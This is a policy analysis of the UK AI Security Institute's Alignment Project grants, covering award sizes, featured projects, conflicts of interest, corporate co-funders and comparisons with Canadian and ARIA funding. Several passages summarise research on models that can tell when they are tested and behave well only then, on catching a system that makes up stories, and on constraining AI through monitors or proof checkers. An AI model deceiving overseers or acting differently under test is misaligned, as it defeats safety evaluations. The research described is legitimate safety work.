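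If 60 projects shared all of it, the average award was £450,000. That is well within the scheme's normal range, but about 50% more than the £300,000 that Irving's figures imply for a typical promising proposal. The four one-year grants to Canadian researchers were C$165,000 each, or about £90,000, so if they are part of the total, the other awards would have averaged more than £450,000.

"Available" is the safer word for February, because AISI was planning another round that would have needed money, and neither announcement gave a total for the awards. The later wording may also be accurate, since AISI could have added projects or enlarged grants between February and August. The change from "60" to "over 60" may reflect this, but it could equally be a loose rewrite of the earlier figure.

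### Three projects AISI chose to describe

AISI highlighted three projects to show the range of its awards. One of these awards went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals.

A language model normally learns from a mixture of facts, opinions and lies. If its training data contains conflicting claims about whether a drug works, the model learns to produce both. LawZero wants to record where each statement came from and how much to trust it, so that the system learns "a company advertised this drug as effective" and treats whether the drug works as a separate question. It also plans to have one component propose hypotheses and another check them, communicating in ordinary language so that people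 can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues a hidden aim.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the second. They work on mechanism design, which starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which people acting in their own interest will produce it. In some auctions, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the seller learns what it is worth to most bidders.

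The two economists and their colleagues want to find such rules for AI systems. They are also studying "memory design", because developers can make an AI system forget, which employers can't do with a person. An overseer might ask a system a question, ask it again when the system has no memory of the first conversation, and compare the answers. A system that was making up a story would have to make up the same one both times to avoid being caught.

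The third project, from Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Training is like rolling a ball across hilly ground, where height represents the model's error. With ordinary methods, the ball loses energy and settles in some hollow, and researchers cannot easily predict which. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and keeps moving. The chance of finding it in any particular region then follows a known formula.

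The Stanford team will test the method on larger models. It will also test whether changing the attention blocks, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, speeds up training. The connection to safety is less direct. Two models can score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, and a predictable optimiser might let developers favour the better-behaved one. But developers would still need a way to describe which regions contain well-behaved models. AISI suggests in its summary that aligned solutions may be more complex than misaligned ones, which could be true but is far from established.

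### How closely the grants follow the lists

AISI's announcement linked to a full list of awardees. The table here covers only ten projects that AISI or the grantees' institutions have described. Each project appears under whichever of the call's eleven lists best fits its title and stated aim, and the middle column gives the leaders' main discipline.

| Project | Leaders' discipline | Closest list in the call |
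|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | AI safety | Probabilistic Methods |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris) | economics | Economic Theory and Game Theory |
| Predictable optimisers (Silverstein, Ganguli) | physics | Learning Theory |
| A mathematical model of misalignment (Van Roy) | machine learning | Learning Theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi) | statistics | Methods for Post-training and Elicitation |
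| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | AI safety | Benchmark Design and Evaluation |
| Game-theoretic guarantees (Jin) | machine learning | Economic Theory and Game Theory |
| Fine-tuning against resistant behaviours (Kong) | statistics | Methods for Post-training and Elicitation |
| Physics data as a benchmark (Kahn) | physics | Learning Theory |
| Risks of rare events (Jiang) | statistics | Probabilistic Methods |

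Two more of the ten projects, besides the one on optimisers, come from Stanford. In *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the university's management science and engineering department says Benjamin Van Roy will model how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi's team will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

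The last four are Canadian. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes them as joining the Alignment Project through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, but does not specify whether they are among AISI's 60. Without them, the comparison covers only six projects.

Bei Jiang's project shows what statistics can offer AI safety research. If a model breaks its safety rules once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a one percent chance of catching a violation. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would still break the rules about 100 times daily. Statisticians have tools for estimating the frequency of events too rare to observe directly. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, other fields use these tools but AI researchers rarely do.

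Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, wants to train models on simulated particle physics data. The researchers know exactly what produced such data, so they can check more cleanly than with web text whether a model has learned the underlying causes or only surface patterns.

None of the ten falls mainly under computational complexity, the list most concerned with debate. LawZero's pair of components, one that proposes and one that checks, comes closest. Six of the ten have leaders from economics, physics or statistics, which fits AISI's aim of attracting researchers from other disciplines. Some of these leaders already worked on AI. Jiang and Linglong Kong already held Canadian research chairs in AI, and Ganguli has studied neural networks for years.

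These counts cannot support percentages for the whole portfolio, because AISI chose three of the projects to show variety and the others come from institutions that publicised their awards. The remaining grants could, for example, include a dozen on debate.

It is also hard to count the projects outside the agenda, because its eleven areas are so broad. Kahn's project falls under learning theory, for example, but may not answer any question AISI listed there. Every applicant had to pick an area on the form, so a table of those choices would probably show few projects outside the agenda, however original they were. It would be better to check whether each project answers a specific question in the call, though two readers would often disagree.

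### What the rejected applications would add

The number of awards alone cannot show whether AISI favoured its own interests, because that also depends on how many people applied to work on each subject. Suppose that 12 of the 60 grants went to projects on debate, one of AISI's interests. If only 40 people had applied to work on debate, 30 percent of them succeeded, compared with about 6 percent of other applicants, which would look like strong favouritism. If 240 had applied, only 5 percent succeeded, compared with almost 9 percent of other applicants, which would suggest that AISI had judged debate proposals more harshly than the rest.

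The geographical figures have the same problem. Applications came from 42 countries, and the winners came from eight. Reviewers may have preferred researchers at famous universities, or most of the good applications may have come from those eight countries.

Success rates alone would not prove bias, since the debate proposals might have been better. Li could separate quality from favouritism at the NIH only because she could follow what rejected applicants published afterwards. AISI could still publish its success rates fairly easily. Its form recorded a priority area for every application, so an eleven-row table could show how many people applied, were shortlisted and won funding in each area, without identifying anyone who was rejected.

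### Early results

Few projects have had time to finish. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the scheme in general, but neither was a strict limit. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell they are being tested. A model that can tell might behave well only during tests, which would make most safety evaluations unreliable.

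One early paper is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), published in September with funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its later training as an assistant. Developers can use it to teach a model how a well-behaved AI system acts, hoping the model will also behave well in situations the later training does not cover.

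OpenAI had already published its own research on alignment midtraining in March. Independent tests are still worth paying for, because companies may rely on the method and a company has less reason to look for failures in its own method. But the paper had two funders, so readers can't tell from the acknowledgements whether the research would have happened without AISI's money.

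## Outside advisers, co-funders and conflicts of interest, 2025 to 2026

People outside AISI could influence the Alignment Project in six ways. Co-funders and expert reviewers had a defined role in choosing projects, but no outsider had one in choosing the research questions.

| Who | When | What they could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators of AISI's teams | before the call | which lists had the most detail |
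| Expert advisers | AISI has not said | the project's "direction and research focus" |
| Readers of the Alignment Forum | from the launch | later versions of the agenda |
| People with questions about the call | until 13 August 2025 | how AISI applied the rules |
| Co-funders | after shortlisting | their own scores and their own money |
| Expert reviewers | after shortlisting | recommendations on the shortlisted proposals |

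The collaborators probably had the most influence on the questions. AISI said on the forum that some lists were more detailed than others partly because of its collaborators' past work, but it did not name the collaborators. Other forum readers first saw the lists on the day the call opened, so their comments came too late for that round.

Applicants could ask AISI questions at a webinar on 11 August and by email for two more days. One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of the award left no time to hire anyone, and AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timelines. AISI published its answers to everyone so that no applicant gained an advantage. AISI could relax a rule in response to such questions, but it had already settled the topics.

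### What the advisers were there to do

The project has seven named advisers. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley helped invent interactive proofs, the part of complexity theory that debate draws on, and Andrea Lincoln is a computer scientist at Boston University. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University work on machine learning. Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist at New York University, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research. Together they cover much of the agenda, but none is an economist, although economics had its own list.

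Descriptions of the advisers' role vary. On the project's home page, AISI wrote that they would "guide the direction and research focus". Schmidt Sciences (2025), a philanthropic co-funder, expected them to guide its "strategy and vision". At the launch, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the project as led by AISI and guided by the board. By February 2026, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as led by the board.

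None of these descriptions explains what the advisers do. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) just quotes the government's launch announcement. AISI does not appear to have published any terms of reference, meeting dates, minutes or advice from the board, so there seems to be no public record that it met. Its membership was also a little uncertain. The government listed Levine as an adviser at the launch, but AISI still had "TBC" (to be confirmed) after her name on the home page when the fund had grown to £27 million, possibly by mistake.

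There is also no record of whether the advisers saw the research questions before publication. The government named the advisers on 30 July 2025, the day AISI published the lists of questions. Both AISI and Schmidt Sciences described the advisers' guidance in the future tense, which suggests that most of their work was meant to come later.

However, Kolter's statement of support, which Schmidt Sciences published that same day, refers to preventing AI systems from taking actions that "pose a risk to our collective security". This is almost word for word the first of the call's two main questions. Kolter, or whoever drafted his statement, had therefore seen at least that question in advance, but that is much less than reviewing eleven lists.

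The other statements are less informative. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees of alignment", in sentences so similar that they probably came from a shared draft. Both are respected theorists who evidently support AISI's preference for proofs, but their statements do not show that they helped form it.

Advisers with no formal power can still help by telling a funder privately that a question is badly framed, or by persuading colleagues to apply. But after July 2025 the board had little left to influence, because AISI had already published the questions and did not hold a second round.

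### What the co-funders could decide

Fifteen organisations back the project besides AISI. Nine backed it at launch, and six more had joined by February 2026. They include philanthropies, investors, four technology companies, and public bodies such as UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Some gave money and others gave computing power, such as cloud credits worth up to £5 million from Amazon Web Services.

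AISI wrote in its application guidance that each co-funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". In its answers to applicants' questions, it limited this to "certain funders". It did not publish the criteria, name the funders that used them or explain how their scores counted alongside the panel's.

Whether a company's scores affected public spending depends on how AISI used them. Suppose the panel gives proposal A eight out of ten and proposal B seven, while a company gives A four and B nine. If AISI averaged the scores, B would beat A by eight to six, and the company would have changed how AISI spent public money. If the company used its scores only to decide what to fund itself, it would fund B, and AISI could still fund A.

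The second arrangement seems more likely. AISI described the funding agreement as a contract between the grantee's institution and "the funder(s)", which implies that different backers paid for different projects. For example, a Canadian research programme paid for four projects by Canadian researchers, two of them at Amii.

Some co-funders also had good reasons to want their own assessment. EPSRC, whose head spoke at the launch, considers itself legally bound to have applications assessed independently, so it would find it hard to hand the decision to another office. Investors normally back only companies they expect to grow, so their opinion may have mattered as much as the panel's for companies seeking investment.

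Letting several funders judge proposals could bring in a wider range of views. At the launch, Amazon's representative talked about control experiments and stress tests, Anthropic's about understanding how AI systems work, and ARIA's about mathematically rigorous assurances. One of them might have supported a proposal that didn't interest another, although ARIA's interest in mathematics is close to that of AISI's own alignment team.

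In its guidance, however, AISI mentioned this right only under the second stage, when the alignment team had already drawn up the shortlist. A co-funder could choose only from the proposals the team had kept, even if it liked an approach the team undervalued.

### Money from AI companies

The four companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. It would fund 12 to 19 projects at an average of £300,000 to £450,000 each. If the total includes Amazon's credits, Amazon and OpenAI together supplied up to 39 percent of it. The government did not give separate figures for Microsoft or Anthropic. According to Transformer, Anthropic's contribution at the launch included computing power.

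City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners "raises further questions about independence". AISI also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and City AM noted that these companies give it access voluntarily. In July 2025, the month the project launched, the British government also signed a strategic agreement with OpenAI that included using AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the two companies had joined the project "amid questions over digital sovereignty".

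A company with this many ties to AISI could influence which research gets funded without asking for anything. Staff might hesitate to fund research that would embarrass the company because they need its models for their tests and hope it will contribute money to the next round. Applicants might expect this and propose research less likely to embarrass the company. Neither effect would show up in the scores.

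The grant terms also allow for company influence after the award. Grantees own their inventions but must give the project a free licence to use them, which the project can sublicense to others. AISI could therefore let its corporate backers use the results, though it has not said it will. This might be desirable, since a safety technique does little good until AI companies adopt it.

The publication terms are more concerning. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. These terms are looser than the open-publication rule of the Systemic AI Safety Grants. There is no public sign that a funder has delayed or blocked a paper, but applicants whose research might make a funder look bad have good reason to ask about restrictions before signing.

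OpenAI has responded to such worries by saying that the research remains independent. It denied any influence on the selection process and argued that the field needs "uncorrelated work", meaning research that would still be useful if the methods the companies rely on failed. It also argued that outsiders should do the many kinds of research in which companies have no special advantage. Some of the awards fit this argument. Bergemann and Morris's work on mechanism design, for instance, seems far removed from an AI company's product development.

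The timing also supports OpenAI. When it announced its grant, the research questions were almost seven months old and AISI had long since drawn up the shortlist. The same is true of Microsoft, but not of Anthropic and Amazon, which were already backers when the call opened. AISI's guidance allowed them to score the full proposals, and neither company said in its launch statement whether it would. AISI could address much of the concern by publishing which funders scored proposals and which projects each one paid for.

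### People with more than one role

Several people and organisations appear in more than one place in the project.

Bengio, an adviser, founded LawZero, one of the three grantees that AISI featured. He is its co-president and scientific director, according to LawZero. He launched it with about $30 million in donations in June 2025, eight weeks before the Alignment Project began. Schmidt Sciences was one of the donors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

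Bengio's roles as founder of LawZero and adviser to the project were both public, but in separate announcements. When AISI announced the award, it mentioned that he had founded LawZero but not that he advised the project. On the same day, the government listed him as an adviser but gave only his posts at the university and at Mila, a Quebec AI institute.

Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, also has a link to LawZero. LawZero's *Team* lists him after the board and the advisory council, among university researchers and the heads of METR and Transluce, two organisations that evaluate AI systems. This suggests that he is some kind of outside adviser. His LawZero profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, describes his career and job at AISI but gives no role or start date at LawZero. If he was already advising LawZero when he reviewed first-stage applications in autumn 2025, he had a tie to one of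 the applicants. AISI has not said whether he read LawZero's application.

Kolter was on OpenAI's board in July 2025, as Transformer noted in its report on the launch, but OpenAI was not yet a backer of the fund. By February 2026 it had given £5.6 million, but the government repeated Kolter's university biography without mentioning OpenAI. If he still held the seat, he was advising the fund while on the board of one of its main donors. Schmidt Sciences was more open about its ties, disclosing at the launch that Kolter held one of its grants and that it had supported Bengio's research.

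The agenda also recommended that applicants consult lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These three alternatives to AISI's view of the field all came from organisations with ties to the project. Levine works at Google DeepMind, Anthropic is a backer, and Shlegeris runs Redwood Research.

Timaeus is a research group that applies learning theory to AI safety, and its staff later merged with some of AISI's. It would be another case if it had won a grant, but neither February announcement mentions one.

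An overlap is not evidence of favouritism, because AISI chose prominent researchers as advisers, and they tend to belong to organisations that write strong proposals. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and LawZero might have won a grant from any panel. The field is so small that avoiding every overlap would have meant excluding many of the people AISI most needed, either as advisers or as applicants. There is also no sign that the advisers helped choose projects.

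However, this last point is hard to reconcile with the government's statement in February that the board led the project. If the board did lead it, Bengio was helping to lead a fund that gave a grant to his own organisation, and AISI should explain how it handled that conflict of interest. If the board did very little, most of the conflict disappears, but AISI also had much less outside guidance than the government implied.

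### Which rules applied

In its one-sentence published rule on conflicts of interest for the project, AISI told applicants that conflicts would be "considered" from the first reviews onwards, to make the assessment fair. The rule did not define a conflict or specify who had to declare one and whether that person would have to step aside. AISI kept Research Sponsors off the final panel, but this dealt with only one kind of conflict.

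UK government rules on grants also applied. The *Government Functional Standard* for grants requires officials to award them in the public's best interest, with governance and controls proportionate to the risks. *Competition for Funding* requires departments to hold a competition unless they can justify an exception, and the Alignment Project's open call met this requirement.

These rules apply less clearly to a fund with private backers. The UK government's *Guidance for General Grants*, updated two weeks before the launch, applies only to grants that departments and their agencies make with Exchequer (central government) money. It would cover a grant from AISI's own budget but apparently not one that OpenAI or Schmidt Sciences paid directly, so two researchers on the same shortlist could have received grants under different rules. AISI did not say in its announcement who paid for LawZero's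 project.

The UK government had already published a fuller disclosure for AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) explains that ministerial appointees like him must declare any private interest that conflicts with their public duties or might appear to. According to the government, Hogarth arranged to gain nothing personally from his shares in the AI company Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of AISI's purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. At his investment firm, Plural, he steps aside from decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope.

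No similar declarations from the project's seven advisers appear to be public. According to the UK government's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), the department published the interests of board and committee members and of people whom ministers appointed directly. Whether the advisers should have been included may depend on whether a minister appointed them or AISI invited them, and neither ministers nor AISI have said publicly which happened. The page's last recorded update was in October 2024, nine months before the government named the advisers.

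ARIA, one of the co-funders, discloses more, publishing a register of interests for its board and programme directors (ARIA, 2026). Board member Kate Bingham's entry lists her directorships at several biotechnology companies, so anyone can compare them with ARIA's grants. The register gives outsiders at least one way to check on programme directors who both set goals and choose projects.

### How a research council would handle the same case

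Research councils have more detailed published rules. UKRI (2023) requires staff as well as outside assessors to declare interests. According to UKRI's *Conflicts of interests*, senior leaders and decision-makers update their declarations every year, and people in certain higher-risk roles must submit a form even if they have nothing to declare. EPSRC also requires an annual declaration from researchers seconded to it who keep a role at their university. It sees many benefits in these dual roles and tries to manage the conflicts instead of banning the roles.

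Other funders have published more exact tests. The *Conflicts of interest policy* of Wellcome, a large British medical charity, covers outside advisers as well as staff. Under the policy, a perceived conflict exists whenever a third party could reasonably think there is a conflict, even if there is none. Under the Australian Research Council's rules, an assessor has a conflict if they have shared funding with a named participant in the past two years, or co-authored or collaborated on research with one in the past four.

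Under rules like these, a council assessing LawZero's proposal would first ask everyone involved to declare their ties to LawZero. Bengio would have an obvious conflict if he took any part in the process. Irving would have to declare whatever role he had at LawZero, and the council would probably not let him assess that application. Both could still help judge the other proposals, since a conflict over one application rarely disqualifies someone from a whole competition.

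The Australian time limits would be harder to apply in AI safety. Bengio publishes with many people, and a four-year rule would exclude his recent co-authors from judging any proposal that named him as a participant. A funder in such a small field could reasonably set a shorter limit, or let a recent co-author comment on a proposal without scoring it, as long as it published the rule.

Kolter's position is more unusual because his tie was to a donor, and rules for grant assessors mostly concern ties to applicants. A research council rarely faces this problem because most of its money comes from the government. Under UKRI's general policy, he would still be expected to declare the link, but doing so would not settle whether a company's director should advise a fund that the company helps fund. AISI needed its own rule for this once OpenAI joined, but it does not appear to have published one.

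AISI may have handled all of these cases properly in private. A council might not announce who left the room for which proposal either, but its applicants can read the rules and know what should have happened. AISI could have added a sentence to its February announcement saying whether Bengio and Irving had stayed out of the decision on LawZero.

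## How other government bodies set priorities and fund AI safety research, 2024 to 2026

Canada and ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, organise AI safety funding differently from AISI. The Canadian government pays an independent research organisation to run funding calls and choose projects. At ARIA, one person writes a programme's goals and then recommends which teams to fund. AISI's Alignment Project falls between these two approaches, because AISI's staff wrote the research questions and chose the shortlist, but a separate panel assessed the full proposals.

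### Two streams in Canada

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) describes two research streams. The National Research Council, a government research organisation, carries out government-directed projects. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds "investigator-led" work by outside scientists.

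CIFAR, a non-profit organisation in Toronto with public and private backers, gets more than half of the institute's money. ISED's *Grants and Contributions* records an agreement worth C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029. That is about £15 million, roughly what the Alignment Project had at launch.

The split resembles the one Haldane's committee proposed in 1918, with the first stream serving the government's own needs. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, reports 13 government-directed projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents. It mentions domestic and international partners but no open competition.

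### Who sets the topics at CIFAR

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, direct CIFAR's programme and lead its research council. In February 2025 the council had nine other members from Canada's three national AI institutes, the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR, according to Lowey (2025) in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

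The two directors explained at a CIFAR webinar that month how they were choosing their first topics. They took guidance from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. They would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and privacy, and leave aside the possibility of a far more intelligent AI threatening human survival. They would not fund research on AI's energy use or other environmental effects.

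Using an international report as a guide made the choice of topics depend less on the directors' own interests. The report did not come entirely from outside, though, because Bengio was then scientific director of Mila, one of the three national institutes represented on the council.

The ministry also has some influence. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for proposals from social scientists and humanities scholars, listed the Canadian institute's priority areas. CIFAR said it was particularly interested in projects that addressed these areas, and applicants had to explain how theirs did. But the areas included alignment, AI-generated content, safer design, real-world effects and the governance of risk, so most AI safety researchers could propose a project that fit.

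CIFAR added 20 groups of its own questions and welcomed topics it had not listed. Some questions were about the field itself, such as what researchers could learn from the history of ideas about safety and risk. CIFAR wanted scholars to engage critically with the concept of safety, so a researcher who thought the field was asking the wrong questions could propose a project on that.

### How CIFAR judged proposals

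For this call, the research council and external experts scored proposals against weighted criteria:

- potential societal impact, 35 percent
- originality and significance, 25 percent
- the applicants' research excellence, 15 percent
- feasibility, 15 percent
- the mix of disciplines in the team, 10 percent

None of the points were specifically for fit with the ministry's priorities, although a reviewer could have taken them into account under significance.

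Under these weights, strength on one criterion can also make up for weakness on another. An applicant with almost no research record could lose all 15 points for excellence and still score 85, whereas the Alignment Project required a pass on every criterion. However, CIFAR only accepted lead researchers with a faculty post at a Canadian university, which excluded most newcomers before scoring.

According to CIFAR, the council also advises on the delivery of the whole programme. Canada has kept the ministry out of choosing grantees, but the council members who judge the proposals also help to steer the programme.

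The arrangement still differs from AISI's. Most council members work elsewhere and meet once a month, so they have less at stake in the funder's own research than AISI's alignment team does. CIFAR has also advertised for council members, opening three places to applicants from the Canadian AI community.

In Canada, the more likely conflict of interest is institutional, because council members come from the institutions that apply for the money. Four of the eight projects funded under this call include a researcher at the University of Toronto or the Université de Montréal, where the two directors work. These are two of the country's largest research universities, so a fair process could easily have produced the same result. CIFAR did not publish the number of applications from each university, name the external experts or include a rule on conflicts of interest in the call. Outsiders therefore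 cannot check its choices for such conflicts any better than they can check AISI's.

### What CIFAR has paid for

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects.

| Awards | Announced | Projects | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 |
| Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year |
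| Catalyst Projects in social science and humanities | March 2026 | 8 | up to C$140,000 over two years |

The first two rows add up to C$2.4 million, which matches the 2025 total in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The first ten grants would also support postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025).

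Solution Networks are larger teams that work together for two or three years. According to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*, Ebrahim Bagheri and Maura Grossman lead one on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri lead the other, on AI models that work less well for people who speak a minority dialect.

The eight newest projects bring social scientists into AI safety research. In one, described in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026), a team will work with Indigenous communities on governing AI as a shared resource, as villages have governed fisheries or pastures. In another, Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, will test when a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust its medical advice too much.

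Some of this work is close to what AISI funds. Clemens Possnig and his colleagues, for instance, want to use quadratic voting to let communities steer how a model behaves, a project that would have fitted AISI's list on economics and game theory. Each voter gets a limited number of credits, and the credits needed to vote on an issue rise with the square of the number of votes cast, so one vote takes one credit and three take nine. People therefore use many credits only on the issues they care about most, and the developer learns how strong their preferences are as well as what they prefer.

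CIFAR's awards are small. A C$100,000 grant is worth about £55,000, near the bottom of the Alignment Project's usual range. If all 24 projects draw on the C$27 million agreement, CIFAR had committed about C$4.2 million, or 15 percent, almost a third of the way through its term. Some of the rest will pay for staff, meetings and training. A slow start also leaves money for problems that nobody had noticed in 2024.

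CIFAR has since invited proposals for up to three more Solution Networks, due by 21 April 2026, according to Memorial University (2026). In its new AI strategy in June, the government promised the three national AI institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute a combined total of over C$200 million, McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

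### Who chose the four Canadian alignment projects

On the day the Alignment Project opened, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million to it through CIFAR, about three percent of the C$29 million that the government said the project's backers had put up. A week later, CIFAR said the money was specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

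The four winners share C$660,000 for the first year, and Brooks reports that each could have a second. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, but the original pledge would cover only two of the extensions.

Neither Brooks nor Amii names the people who chose the projects. CIFAR had told Canadian researchers to apply through AISI's website, so they presumably entered the same competition as other applicants, and AISI's alignment team presumably made the first cut. AISI's reviewers and moderation board may then have picked the projects and passed the Canadian ones to CIFAR for payment. Or CIFAR may have used its right as a co-funder to do its own scoring and picked four of the shortlisted Canadian projects.

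The size of the awards slightly favours the second account. Applicants to the Alignment Project proposed their own budgets, and four independent budgets are unlikely to have all come to exactly C$165,000, so somebody probably set a standard amount for the Canadian awards. CIFAR often sets standard amounts in its own calls. This is only weak evidence, because a funder can set the amount without choosing the winners.

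Three of the four winners, Zhijing Jin, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, were already Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a title that Papernot and Régis also hold. If CIFAR chose the winners, it would have known these three researchers' work well. AISI's reviewers might equally have ranked them highly, since the chairs go to leading researchers.

Canada normally keeps this stream of research at a distance from its own ministry. But for these four projects, under either account, it accepted a list of questions, and probably a first selection, from another country's government office.

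Reserving the money for Canadians may also have changed who won. If reviewers ranked a German proposal 65th and a Canadian one 70th, and general funds ran out after the 60th, only the Canadian proposal would get a grant. Governments have good reasons to spend at home, but a scheme with several funds reserved this way does not award grants strictly in order of merit.

### Priorities that several governments share

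The Alignment Project's home page lists Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, among its backers. The institute joined after AISI had drawn up the shortlist, so it had no say in the research questions or what was on it. A small institute can support research this way without running its own call or review panel, but it has to accept most of AISI's judgement.

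Governments can also set priorities together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where members announced money for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video). Canada and Australia lead this work, and the network published a research agenda for it in July 2025. In its account of the agenda, ISED does not mention a joint fund or a common way of choosing projects.

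The network's agenda did reach a funding call. When CIFAR listed the Canadian institute's priorities that October, synthetic content came first. Six of the 20 groups of questions were about generative AI and synthetic content, including how well content-origin labels work in practice. Papernot had already named the subject as an emerging issue in February, so Canadian researchers may have influenced the agenda as much as it influenced them.

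The members' other joint work has mostly been testing. Singapore and Britain led an exercise to evaluate models in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also mostly sets standards and tests models. Governments can run a shared test once they agree on a method, without having to agree on whose researchers get the money, as they would for a shared grant scheme.

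### One director's plan at ARIA

ARIA has its own Act of Parliament and a budget of £800 million. ARIA (2024) says it is highly independent in how it makes decisions and distributes money. AISI lacks this independence because it is an office of central government. Each ARIA programme director writes a thesis, a public document that explains what they want to make possible and how, and then builds a set of projects around it.

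David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wrote the thesis for Safeguarded AI. He published a first version in February 2024 and revised it after inviting public comments and talking to experts (Dalrymple 2024, *Safeguarded AI*). AISI, by contrast, published its lists of alignment questions on the day it opened the call.

Dalrymple's idea was to use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. For an electricity grid, for example, people first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI system then designs a controller and writes a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small, simple program checks the proof. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking it is much easier, so people only have to trust the checker, the model and the specification. Dalrymple called this arrangement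 a gatekeeper and hoped it would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through such systems.

He divided the £59 million programme into three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to make AI systems good at using them, and applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials.

*Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, said Dalrymple would hand out between £10 million and £50 million "to pursue his research agenda". The post enthusiastically supported this, arguing that a different approach was worth betting on because the usual ones seemed very unlikely to work. A committee would probably have spread the money more widely.

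The funded projects closely reflect Dalrymple's thesis. Part of the plan relies on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, which his team hopes can join many kinds of model in one language. At least six of the theory projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* have a form of the word "category" in their titles. ARIA had told applicants in advance that it wanted a particular kind of mathematics, a preference that might look like favouritism at a research council. Matteo Capucci and David Corfield, who lead two of the six projects, are listed as independent researchers, whereas the Alignment Project required lead applicants to have an employer.

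### How ARIA's directors choose teams

Applicants to ARIA's programmes first submit a concept paper of no more than three pages (ARIA, 2024). The director and at least one external reviewer read it, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. Discouraged applicants can still submit one, whereas rejection at the first stage of the Alignment Project was final.

At least three experts besides the director then assess each full proposal, two of them from outside ARIA. They give scores and recommendations, but none of them can advance or reject a proposal. ARIA does not add up or average the scores. It expects proposals to "spike", or be outstanding on some criteria even if weak on others. The director meets the reviewers to discuss each proposal and puts together a portfolio.

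The director must then defend the choices at a formal internal meeting at ARIA, and the chief executive gives final approval. A director with a real or perceived conflict of interest cannot see the proposal concerned, and another director takes over. AISI said in its published rule only that it would consider conflicts.

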